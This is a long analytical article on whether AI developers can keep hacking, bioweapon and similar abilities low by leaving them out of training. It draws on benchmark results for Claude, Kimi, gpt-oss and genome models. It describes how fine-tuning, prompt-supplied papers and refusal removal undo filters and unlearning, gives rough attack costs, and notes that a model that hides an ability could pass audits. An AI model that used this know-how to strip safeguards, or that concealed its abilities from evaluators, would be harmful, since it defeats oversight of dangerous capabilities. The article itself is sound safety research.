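An ability that nobody trains for can be nearly absent in one model and strong in another released soon afterwards, so it is hard to infer a model's level from the training policy alone. Anthropic described its policies for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 in much the same terms, but Sonnet 5 produced no full exploits on ExploitBench and solved only 3.3% of the CyScenarioBench challenges, a tenth of Opus 5's rate.

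### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. The distinction matters because knowing about a flaw is often not enough to do harm. Cheng and colleagues explain that demonstrating a bug exists doesn't show that an attacker could use it. In their tests that May, every model could trigger the flaws in ExploitBench, but only Mythos Preview turned any of them into a full exploit on the standard setup, succeeding with 21 of the 41.

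SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic presents Opus 5's weakness at exploitation as a deliberate result of not training it on offensive tasks. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 5* that the model can't string together many exploits the way Mythos 5 can, partly because Anthropic avoided this training.

The finer scores mostly fit this reading. In the ExploitBench runs where the testers encouraged the models to keep going, Opus 4.8 completed an average of 5.56 of the 16 steps, Opus 5 completed 10.14, and Mythos 5 completed 10.80. Opus 5 closed 87% of the gap between the other two models on steps completed, compared with 75% on full exploits, so it often got most of the way and failed near the end. On OSS-Fuzz, Opus 4.8 earned full marks on no targets, Opus 5 on 4, and Mythos 5 on 13. Opus 5 therefore closed 31% of the gap on full marks, compared with 99% when any success counts.

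But OSS-Fuzz seems to have a ceiling, so Opus 5 may be further behind than the 99% figure suggests. Anthropic later tested a stronger model, Mythos 5.1, which earned full marks on 17 targets but had some success on only 78.7% of all targets, slightly fewer than either Mythos 5 or Opus 5. If three models of differing skill all stop just below 80%, the test probably doesn't measure how they differ at finding flaws.

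Anthropic also cites the Firefox test as evidence that Opus 5 finds flaws well, because Opus 5 made at least partial progress in 87.2% of trials, compared with 90.0% for Mythos 5. But the test starts from crashes an earlier model had already found, so partial progress is better understood as an early stage of exploitation. The evidence that Opus 5 matches Mythos 5 at finding flaws therefore comes mainly from OSS-Fuzz.

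### The UK institute's network simulations

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, came to a different overall view. It tested early versions of Opus 5 on three simulated networks, allowing up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and concluded that Opus 5 "performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview". Anthropic reproduced the institute's findings word for word.

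Opus 5 completed "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network, in 8 of 10 attempts, comparable to both Mythos models. "Doing Life" is a similar network with basic defences added, such as anti-virus software on every machine. Opus 5 got to step 22 of 23 on it, one step further than any earlier model, although on average it completed fewer steps than the Mythos models.

The remaining simulation, "Cooling Tower", represents an industrial control system. Mythos Preview had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 5 never completed it but got further on average than Mythos 5.

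Opus 5 trails Mythos 5 by 36 percentage points on Firefox exploits but equals it at breaking into a company. The most likely explanation is that the two tasks require different skills. The institute builds its networks around weaknesses that are common in real organisations, including outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker who patiently works through known weaknesses may never need to write a difficult new browser exploit, which is the part Opus 5 does worst.

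That doesn't explain why Opus 5 was 13 points behind on CyScenarioBench, which also measures long operations. Irregular's simulated defenders react, while the institute's simulations only record alarms, and Opus 5 may cope less well when defenders respond. Both samples are also small, at nine challenges and ten attempts, and the institute tested early versions of the model.

The institute concluded that Opus 5 can attack small company networks with weak security once it has access to them. The remaining gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 offers these companies little protection, though it matters more to makers of heavily defended products such as web browsers.

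Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 in some respects, so Anthropic gave it filters much like those on Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, instead of relying on the lack of training. A probe reads the model's internal activity in every conversation, and a classifier examines whatever the probe flags. The main exception is that any user may ask Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code, since programmers need this to secure their own software.

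### Why the Claude comparison is not a clean experiment

To measure the effect of leaving out hacking practice, Anthropic would need two versions of Opus 5 that differed only in that practice. Instead, it compared three models that differ in many other ways. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 in every area, most of all in coding, computer use and long professional tasks, so the table shows the combined effect of all these changes.

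The baseline may also have been artificially low. If Anthropic continued its Opus 4.7 experiment with Opus 4.8 and then dropped it for Opus 5, some of the increase would come from no longer suppressing the skill, and spillover from other training would explain less of it.

The gap to Mythos 5 is even harder to interpret. On Anthropic's index of general ability, which combines the results of many benchmarks, Opus 5 scores 160.7 and Mythos 5 scores 159.5. The margins of error overlap widely, so the two models are about equal. Since Opus 5 still didn't match Mythos 5 on exploitation, hacking must depend on something besides general ability, and Opus 5's lack of hacking practice is an obvious candidate.

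But Anthropic doesn't say in its account of the tests whether it trained Mythos 5 on hacking. If it did, the gap may be a fair measure of what such training adds. If it trained neither model on hacking, the restraint explains none of the gap, which may instead come from Mythos 5's size. Mowshowitz writes that Mythos 5 has a "big model smell" that most tasks don't require, but long chains of exploits may require it.

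### After Opus 5

By September 2026 the gap had closed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) presents the next Opus model, released on 22 September, as equal to Fable 5.1 on most work and cheaper to run than Opus 5. Anthropic reports in the summary of the model's system card that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every hacking test in the card.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 98.0% of Firefox trials and a full exploit in 222 of the 410 ExploitBench runs. Opus 5 produced a working exploit in 52.4% of Firefox trials and a full exploit in 99 ExploitBench runs.

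Anthropic stated that it didn't train Opus 5 on hacking, but the summary of Opus 5.5's hacking tests includes no such statement. There are two possible explanations, and neither is encouraging. The company may have changed its policy, which would mean the restraint lasted for only a few models. Or it may have kept the policy and left out the statement, which would mean an Opus model went from trailing the Mythos line to overtaking it in two months despite the restraint.

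Sonnet 5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, was weak enough at hacking to need only the lighter safeguards of Opus 4.7 and 4.8. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sonnet 5.5 was the first Sonnet with the cyber limits Anthropic had reserved for its best models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that they are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and computer security. Anthropic now limits public access to its models' strongest hacking ability, and it is unclear whether it still limits the ability itself in any model.

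### Moonshot's paired builds

Moonshot came closer to a clean experiment with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it announced in October 2026 and planned to release with open weights. The company trained a filtered build for release, with security material removed from the training data, and an unfiltered build for comparison. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the unfiltered build solved 90.5% of the tasks and the filtered build solved 81.0% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

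On its Kimi website, Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily as post-training grew. It traced the rise to security content scattered through the general mid-training data and to security tasks among the reinforcement learning exercises. It then removed both but kept the general coding tasks.

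For each problem, the model receives a program's source code, its compiled version and a short hint. The flaws are recent and come from widely used software such as Linux, with the usual defences switched on. A model passes if it runs code of its choosing within three attempts. Moonshot has not published the test, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

The share of K3.1 Pro's improvement that the cut removed is:

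(90.5 − 81.0) / (90.5 − 33.3) = 9.5 / 57.2 ≈ 0.17

The cut removed about a sixth of the gain, and the released model was still more than twice as successful as K3.

This calculation may slightly understate the effect of the cut, because a model that already solves nine tasks in ten has little room to show a difference. The cut doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19.0%. Statisticians often compare the logarithm of the odds of success in such cases, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On that scale the cut removed about 27% of the gain, so most of the improvement remained by either measure.

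The five sixths reflects more than spillover, however. The cut covered only mid-training and reinforcement learning, so the model had presumably already read a good deal about computer security during pretraining. Moonshot's filter may also have missed some material. A more thorough cut might have removed more than a sixth.

Maier writes that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose and that the skill came along with broad coding data. That is generous, since the training mix included security tasks, but it may accurately describe how they got there. A developer that collects hundreds of thousands of programming exercises will pick up some security problems without looking for them. Moonshot had to search for that material and remove it, but a developer can say it didn't deliberately train for hacking without doing so.

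Removing explicit security material did not obviously damage Kimi's ordinary work. Its reported score on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0 was 65.7%, compared with 66.4% for Opus 5.5. This suggests that a developer can make such a cut without losing too much ordinary ability. But hacking depends mostly on coding ability, which Moonshot kept, and this helps explain why the cut achieved so little.

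### Why coding practice improves hacking

In reinforcement learning for coding, a model might receive a faulty program and tests that the repaired version must pass. To succeed regularly, the model has to read code it has never seen, guess why it fails, run it to check the guess, and revise the guess when the result doesn't fit. On larger tasks, it has to do this for hours without losing track of the goal.

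Exploiting a flaw involves nearly all the same work as debugging. An attacker also starts with a program that misbehaves and works out exactly why, but then looks for a way to use the fault instead of repairing it. A filter that removes everything labelled as security from the training data leaves the debugging exercises in place, so the model still gets most of the practice it needs to exploit flaws.

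The design of the tests supports this account. Irregular designed CyScenarioBench to expose problems that appear only in long operations, which Anthropic lists as context drift, wrong turns, plans that lead nowhere and poor troubleshooting. An AI assistant preparing a company's accounts can fail in all of these ways, and training that fixes these problems in accounting will probably also make it better at hacking.

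Persistence also seems to matter. In half of the ExploitBench runs, the testing software prompted the model to keep trying if it stopped early. This raised Opus 5's average from 9.62 steps to 10.14. The gain was small, but it required no new knowledge of security.

One of Mythos Preview's exploits is harder to explain by recalled facts. Cheng and colleagues describe a Chrome flaw whose known exploits worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. Lee, who helped create the benchmark, said he had privately discussed the plan it used with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. No public information about that technique existed, so no filter could have removed it from the training data. The model had to understand how the software worked and carry out a complicated plan.

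K3.1 Pro behaved similarly on a harmless project, in which Moonshot asked it to build a simulation of a walking human. The figure at first fell over within seconds. When adjusting the training rewards failed to improve the arm movements, the model ran experiments on the simulator itself instead, Kimi reports. Over 167 rounds of work it corrected 36 errors in the calculations for the shoulder muscles, according to Maier, and the figure eventually walked for 11.2 seconds. Engineers and attackers would both want a model that tests its tools and traces faults to their source.

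A developer could go further than Moonshot did by also dropping the coding exercises that most resemble exploitation, such as finding bugs in how a program uses memory. But programmers who write operating systems and browsers need help finding such bugs, and would probably choose a rival's model.

### Rare facts and general skill

Models got better at hacking without being deliberately trained for it because so much other training improves that skill. An ability that depends on rare facts should be more likely to stay low. Coding exercises don't teach a model how to grow a particular virus, so once a developer has filtered out the few documents that do, as O'Brien and colleagues did, other training is unlikely to supply that knowledge.

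To judge whether a capability will stay low without deliberate training, a developer can ask where else the model might learn it. A model may have almost nowhere to learn the recipe for an obscure poison, but it can learn persuasion and photo geolocation from ordinary text and pictures that no developer would remove from the training data. Abilities like these will tend to improve with each new model, so a low score today is weak evidence that the next version will also score low.

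Hacking draws on both facts and skill, and Moonshot's result roughly indicates how much each contributes. Removing explicit security material from the later stages of training reduced the gain by between a sixth and just over a quarter, depending on the scale. The reduction would presumably be larger on a test of recalled facts about known flaws and smaller on a test that required something new.

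The same is true within biology and chemistry. Anthropic found that Opus 5 scored significantly higher than Opus 4.8 on its automated tests of chemical and biological risk, and about the same as Mythos 5. In some of these tests, the model has to design genetic sequences or predict how a modified virus shell will behave, which takes more than remembering a protocol. Anthropic also measures and reports how useful its models are to life scientists, so some of this improvement may have been intended. But even if a developer filtered out every dangerous recipe, its models' scores on tests like these could still rise, because the tests require the same analysis that makes a model useful in an ordinary laboratory.

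## Does the restraint survive fine-tuning?

A low score measures a model only as its developer released it. Anyone who downloads the weights can keep training the model, so the score that matters for an open-weight release is the one an attacker could reach with a realistic amount of money, skill and data. If an afternoon of fine-tuning restores a chemistry or hacking ability, the developer's restraint delays an attacker by only a few hours.

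Fine-tuning that removes the restraint matters less when people can reach a model only through its developer's service. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that OpenAI couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. The developer of a private model can also watch for misuse and close accounts. Researchers have sometimes undone safeguards through developers' own fine-tuning services, and anyone who stole the weights would avoid the developer's checks. But the developer usually gets several chances to notice and respond.

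### Revealing, relearning and teaching

Fine-tuning can raise a low score in three ways. It can reveal an ability that was already in the weights. It can help the model relearn something with little training, because the model already has most of what it needs. Or it can teach the model an ability almost from scratch, as the original developer would have had to.

The training data an attacker needs is a good clue to whether fine-tuning uncovered a hidden ability, helped the model relearn a lost one, or taught it a new one. A hidden ability often returns after a few examples of the model complying with requests, or even after training on something unrelated. Relearning requires the missing material, but far less of it than the original training would have used. Teaching a new ability takes a lot of material and computation, and the result may still be poor.

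To measure how much of an ability has come back, researchers need paired builds, so that they can compare the fine-tuned model with a version that had no restraint:

share recovered = (score after fine-tuning − score before) / (score of unrestrained version − score before)

A share of 1 means the attacker has completely undone the restraint. Without the unrestrained version to compare against, a rising score shows that fine-tuning helped, but not how much of the lost performance it recovered.

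### Why refusals and unlearned facts come back

Refusal training leaves the ability in place, so undoing that training only reveals what the model could already do. Casper and colleagues note that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reported that a few steps of fine-tuning could remove unlearning as well as refusal training, even though unlearning targets the model's knowledge and not just its behaviour. Each step adjusts the model's weights once, using a small batch of text. The team proposed a method called TAR, which they said could withstand hundreds of steps. O'Brien and colleagues later decided against using TAR as a comparison because other researchers had found that it struggled to resist fine-tuning and made models less fluent. *Open-Weight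 LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reported that more recent defences also fail against simple attacks.

Rathi and Radford compared unlearning with filtering, using the unlearning method that Li and colleagues proposed alongside the WMDP test. They fine-tuned each model on medical text until it predicted such text as well as a model trained on everything. At 1.8 billion weights, the unlearned model needed about a thirteenth as many tokens as the model trained with token removal. The unlearned model started out much worse at predicting medical text, but its errors fell steeply almost at once, as one would expect if unlearning had only hidden the knowledge.

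Document filtering did much worse in the same test. The unlearned model needed about two thirds as many tokens as the document-filtered one, so removing whole documents gave only a modest advantage over unlearning. This should concern developers, because document filtering is the simpler and more familiar kind.

### What Deep Ignorance tested

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., released August 2025, presented at ICLR 2026) reports a much larger advantage for document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues trained their 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, including an unfiltered one for comparison.

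The strong version of their filter removed every document flagged by the list of biological terms, about 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of mid-training documents. The weak version filtered the pretraining text the same way, but in mid-training it also used the classifier and removed only about 5%. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 chips, and neither version noticeably harmed general ability.

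The team's cleaned-up versions of the WMDP biology test matter even more in a fine-tuning study, because a model can learn to exploit patterns in the questions during the attack and appear to have regained the knowledge. In one failed experiment, the team rewrote biology papers to contain false information and added them to the training data, hoping to make the real facts harder to learn later. Scores often rose instead. False papers are a poor way to learn true facts, so the team suspects that the biological vocabulary helped the models exploit those patterns. Even the cleaned-up tests probably reward some guesswork.

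For the main attack, the researchers fine-tuned the models on two passes through 24,453 biology documents from the WMDP project, a total of about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They ran the attack four times, adjusting all the weights in two runs and only a small set of added weights in the other two. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining had generally failed within a few dozen steps, or a few hundred at most.

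The team also tested circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. Before any attack, it did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions. But it quickly stopped working when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, which was not chosen to teach biology. The fine-tuning revealed knowledge still in the weights. The same training left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged, which is good evidence that they lacked the knowledge.

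Document filtering lasted much longer in O'Brien and colleagues' test than in Rathi and Radford's, partly because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much rather than too little. Rathi and Radford set their filter to balance missed documents against wrongly removed ones. They also filtered medicine, a broader subject, so more of it probably survived in documents about other things. The two teams compared filtering with different safeguards and measured recovery differently, so neither result gives a general figure for how long filtering lasts.

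The *Deep Ignorance* result has limits. The unfiltered model scored only about 50% on the original biology test, so the filter had a modest amount of knowledge to keep out. The filtered models also did surprisingly badly against an attack that adjusts a model's internal activity directly instead of retraining it. That attack raised their scores on multiple-choice questions but not on questions without visible options, so the gain may have come from better guessing rather than recovered knowledge.

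### The price of undoing a filter

Ten thousand steps is far more than earlier defences withstood, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it is still not many. Someone who can run 100 steps already has the chips, software and expertise to run thousands. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such attack on the 6.9-billion-weight model would cost about $50 in rented computing. They treat this as enough to reverse the safeguard, but the filtered models had not fully caught up when the attack ended, so fully restoring the capability would probably cost somewhat more.

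An attacker may find suitable data harder to get than computing power. Judging by the cost of the WMDP project, O'Brien and colleagues think assembling a good collection might take tens of thousands of dollars and expert help. Material on a real weapon might be harder to gather than the fairly harmless papers they used. They also point out that nobody has measured how the effort put into such a collection affects the resulting model.

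The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that the need for machine learning expertise offers little lasting protection when companies are building agents to automate AI research. An attacker could ask one model to do the engineering needed to retrain another. The attacker would still have to pay for data and computing, but would no longer need to know how to run the training.

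### Giving the model the missing facts

An attacker who has the right documents may not need to fine-tune, since a filtered model can use a research abstract placed in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions written by a language model. A non-expert would find these questions hard without the abstract and trivial with it.

Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models stopped them from using the abstracts, so the two methods partly cover each other's weaknesses. But no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the abstract. These questions were the easiest kind of lookup, because each answer was in a single short text. The experiment didn't test whether the models could work out a procedure from several papers, which would be harder.

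In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues played down the risk that a model could look up facts left out of its weights, because a person could read the same papers without its help. Kyle O'Brien, the lead author, now thinks this argument was based too heavily on the chatbots of the time. A person might find a paper and not know what to do with it, but an agent can read it, plan the work and keep going for hours. Leaving facts out of the weights therefore protects less against such an agent.

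### Genome and protein models

Fine-tuning can more easily undo filtering in models trained on genetic or protein sequences than in models trained on ordinary text, because these models are small, their developers usually release the weights, and most of the sequences removed by filtering are in public databases.

The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a version with 7 billion weights on some of the excluded sequences. Within an hour of training on one chip, it could predict the sequences of a closely related, unseen virus about as well as it predicted harmless sequences from its original training data. The improvement carried over poorly to more distant relatives.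 The model's measured uncertainty fell by about a fifth in one test and did not fall significantly in another, even after the longest run.

Maiwald and colleagues also compared the model's predictions of how mutations affect a virus with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. After about 29 hours of computing on one chip, the correlation rose from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of ESM-2, a protein model trained without such a filter. That is still weak, and ESM-2 is a low target because, as they note, it does relatively poorly on viral proteins.

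Wei and colleagues found that the filtered model already contained some useful information before any fine-tuning. They fitted a simple statistical formula to the model's internal activity, and its predictions of mutation effects matched those of a model trained without the filter. So the filter had partly hidden the ability instead of preventing it. But they used laboratory results to fit the formula, so the model did not supply all of the knowledge.

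Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, also fine-tuned Evo 2 on excluded viral genomes. According to Maiwald and colleagues, this improved some of its risky abilities, but the study had no unfiltered version of Evo 2 for comparison. It therefore can't show what share of the lost ability fine-tuning restored. Wei and colleagues had the same problem because their benchmark was a different kind of model.

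Maiwald and colleagues solved this problem by training their own filtered and unfiltered models, using the ESM-2 design at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. After fine-tuning on the removed viral proteins, the filtered models matched the unfiltered models' average performance in predicting both sequences and mutation effects. This cost between $47 and $79 in the most expensive case. The fine-tuned models became slightly worse at predicting non-viral proteins, but this loss was far smaller than their gain on viral ones.

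One of their results is encouraging. When they removed only some groups of viruses, the model mostly lost ability on those groups, and training on other viruses didn't make up for it. An attacker therefore needs reasonably specific data, and controlling access to that data could help. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* similarly concludes that filtering in biological models slows or deters misuse but doesn't block it.

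### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes a hypothetical attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and more than a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's researchers took the attacker's role and trained the larger gpt-oss model with the company's own reinforcement learning methods.

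Researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model still scored as well as before on a difficult science exam. On one set of written biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored above the human experts. The training also included biological material, so some of that gain was new ability, but much of it must have come from the model no longer refusing.

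Next, the researchers tried to make the model as capable as possible at biology by training it to use a web browser and giving it specialist questions. It improved on many tests but remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the team had created extra training data for this. Revealing knowledge the model already has seems easier than teaching it this kind of judgement.

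The fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than o3, then one of OpenAI's stronger models, on one of the company's biology tests and lower on the others. On four tests run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average. The researchers also trained gpt-oss on hacking puzzles, and it still did worse than o3. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither fine-tuned version reached the company's "High" danger level, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat.

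Fine-tuning gpt-oss is a much more realistic test than checking whether the released model refuses. But the result applies only to gpt-oss, because fine-tuning starts from what a model can already do. A developer has to repeat the test for each stronger open model, and few attackers or outside testers could match OpenAI's methods.

OpenAI also examined the effect of halving several of the biology datasets used to train gpt-oss. It compared the model with o4-mini, a private model of similar general ability trained without this cut. After the researchers removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would suggest. The cut therefore had no visible effect, and an attacker would have had little to restore. This is at best a test of using less biology data, though Casper and colleagues cite it as a case where filtering failed. OpenAI also filtered the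 text for weapons-related material, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that filter.

### Whether filtering scales

Kyle O'Brien now warns that filtering alone can't make an open-weight model safe, because attackers can fine-tune it on the filtered-out material or put that material in the prompt. Casper and colleagues, including O'Brien, argue more generally that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. On this view, a developer can only hope to make the attack difficult enough to discourage most people.

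Stronger models may also work out the missing facts from general principles. To prevent this, a developer might have to remove so much chemistry that the model would be little use to scientists. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from filtered text.

The scaling studies published in 2026 are more encouraging. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026), which introduced the GRAM method, found that filtering had a greater effect on larger models, across sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Rathi and Radford found the same pattern, as did Maiwald and colleagues in protein models. Larger models learn more from the same documents, so removing those documents affects them more.

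Filtered models can keep improving on the removed subject while falling further behind unfiltered ones. As the protein models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the filtered models improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations, and 99% as much on non-viral proteins. A large filtered model could therefore eventually become more capable on the removed subject than the small unfiltered models that worry people today.

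Maiwald and colleagues also have some evidence that a model can partly make up for missing data by training on related subjects. They fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only. Its predictions for viral proteins improved enough to close 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's performance before fine-tuning. The unfiltered model also improved when fine-tuned on the same data, so it stayed ahead.

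The studies disagree about how the effort needed to undo a filter grows with model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed fewer fine-tuning tokens relative to the computing used to pretrain them, while Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a greater share of the original number of tokens. The teams set their training budgets differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. In the protein study, the absolute cost clearly rose with model size. If it kept rising in proportion to the number of weights, restoring a model with a trillion weights would cost about $16,000 to $26,000. This is a crude guess from small models of a different kind, but it suggests that size alone won't make the attack too expensive for a well-funded group.

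Roland and colleagues tested a much weaker attacker, who had about half a million tokens of the missing material. Filtering and GRAM resisted the attack far better than unlearning did. The team expects attackers with much more data to recover at least part of the capability. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 600 times as many tokens as the one Roland's team tested.

These scaling studies show that a larger model is unlikely to learn a subject from the small amount of material that filtering misses. None of them tested whether a larger filtered model could find the missing information with a search tool and use it to complete a long task, so they don't address O'Brien's concern about agents. That concern is likely to become more important as models improve.

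### What fine-tuning would do to the five abilities

The same attack would have different effects on voice imitation, weapons chemistry, persuasion, photo geolocation and hacking. There is direct evidence for only a few of these, so the estimates below are partly inferred from how each ability works.

An attacker who wanted a speech model to imitate voices would mostly be uncovering an ability it already had. Kyutai left only the encoder out of its first public speech model, so an attacker would have to train a replacement but would not have to teach the model to speak. A model trained on a single voice would need more work, but recordings of other people are easy to find.

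Whether restraint in weapons chemistry survives fine-tuning depends on how the developer imposed it. If the model only refuses, fine-tuning exposes the knowledge it already has. If the developer thoroughly filtered out the relevant documents, the attacker has to find them and teach the model the subject, though its general chemistry knowledge makes this easier. Anthropic's experimental filter reduced the model's margin over random guessing by only about a third, so many facts might not need to be taught. None of the fine-tuning studies gives a separate result for chemistry, so this estimate relies on results from biology and medicine. Teaching practical laboratory skill would be closer to starting from nothing, as OpenAI's difficulty with faulty protocols suggests.

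An attacker needs little or no retraining to get a persuasive model. Ordinary instructions bring out most of the ability, and fine-tuning can remove most of the refusals, as it did with GPT-4o. Making the model more persuasive than that is harder, since Hackenburg and colleagues got no reliable gain from fine-tuning open models on successful conversations. Most attackers would gain more from drawing out the ability a model already has than from the small improvement further training might add.

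A model's skill at photo geolocation is partly hidden and easy to improve. Fine-tuning could remove the model's refusals or its habit of giving vague answers, and its knowledge of signs, plants and buildings would still be there. Training on photos with known locations could then make it more precise, as Liu and colleagues did with ETHAN. An attacker interested in one city could collect street-level photos of it, which are much easier to obtain than papers on a restricted virus.

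If a model is already a strong programmer, fine-tuning it to hack mostly means bringing out skills it still has and reteaching those it lost. Moonshot's filtered build of Kimi K3.1 Pro still solved 81% of the company's exploitation tasks, so an attacker would have only a small gap to close by putting security exercises back into the training. Moonshot reportedly didn't address in its launch post whether fine-tuning would restore the missing skill. An attacker would have to teach a weaker programmer much more, and OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that even expert training on hacking puzzles has limited results when the model starts from a low level.

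## How can outsiders check that a capability was left alone?

A developer that says it left an ability alone for safety is making four claims:

- It kept certain data or practice tasks out of training.
- The finished model is weak at the ability.
- The model is weak because it lacks the ability, not because it hides it.
- The next version will follow the same policy.

Any of these claims can be true without the others. For example, Anthropic may well have left hacking practice out of Opus 5's training, but the UK AI Security Institute found the model about as good as Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks. Outsiders therefore need different evidence for each claim, and they have the least about training data.

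### Checking the training data

In a full audit, the developer would hand over its data, its training code and its checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The auditor could then repeat the whole training run to see whether the data produces the model, but this would take as much computation as the original run.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed cheaper tests. A model predicts text it has just trained on a little better than text it has never seen. For a document *d* and a given checkpoint, the team measures:

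memorization = average loss on unseen text − loss on *d*

A model's memorization of a document jumps at the first checkpoint after it trains on that document, then slowly fades. If the developer lists a batch of documents and the jump doesn't appear where it should, the list is probably false. An auditor can check a small sample of the data this way and rerun only the parts of training that look suspicious. The checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation used in the original run.

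Choi and colleagues tried this check on small models and don't claim that it is provably secure. They accept that a check that uses so little compute will almost certainly miss a false list that differs from the true one by only a few items. This matters here because there might be only a few dangerous documents on a particular nerve agent.

A developer could also train on forbidden material first and then present the resulting model as the starting point of an honest run. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would supply training data, raises this problem and suggests checking the whole chain of checkpoints. It also predicts that companies will be reluctant to share these records for commercial reasons. Even Moonshot, which is more open than most developers, published the weights and code of Kimi K3 but only described how it collected the data, according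 to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*.

Cryptography may one day let a developer prove what it trained on without showing anyone the data. A zero-knowledge proof shows an auditor that a calculation is correct while keeping its inputs secret. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) judged that proving a language model's entire training run was still impractical. One earlier system needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a small image-recognition network.

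Their own method instead has the developer prove how well the finished model predicts text that the auditor chooses. Before seeing the text, the developer commits to the model's weights by giving the auditor a kind of cryptographic fingerprint of them, so it can't swap in another model later. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor can check the proof in under half a second.

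The result is evidence of a model's score, not of what it was trained on. The method can still compare two committed models, so a developer could in principle prove how much worse its filtered build is at predicting weapons text than its unfiltered one, while keeping both private. But predicting short passages is very different from hacking a network for hours. A model that hides its knowledge could also get the same certificate as one that never had it.

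### Testing for a low score

Testing is simpler because outsiders only need to run the model. A high score shows that the ability is not low. A low score is weaker evidence that the ability is low, because a better prompt, more attempts or better tools might have raised the score.

The official test of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, shows how tentative such results can be. The UK institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, released their results in July in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and NIST describes them as preliminary. According to TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack*, K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench but achieved a full exploit on none of its 41 tasks, while the most capable comparison models achieved an average of 20. The agencies could run only some of their tests because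 of how K3 was hosted, and they based their overall estimate on ExploitBench alone.

Even a reliable low score doesn't show that the developer's restraint caused it. The best evidence that it did comes from comparing paired models, such as those O'Brien and colleagues trained with identical settings but different data.

The drawback is the cost of a second training run. A common estimate of the computation needed is:

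training computation ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training one of the *Deep Ignorance* models, which has 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens took an estimated 2.3 × 10²² operations. Training a hypothetical model with a trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens would take about 5,000 times as many, and few companies would pay to do that twice.

A developer could train a smaller pair of models, but filtering tends to have a greater effect on larger models, so the smaller pair would probably understate the effect on a larger model. Or it could restrict only the later stages of training and repeat only those. This presumably made Moonshot's comparison practical, but it leaves in place whatever the model learned in pretraining. Scores also vary by chance between training runs, so one pair can't establish a small effect.

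### Telling "cannot" from "does not"

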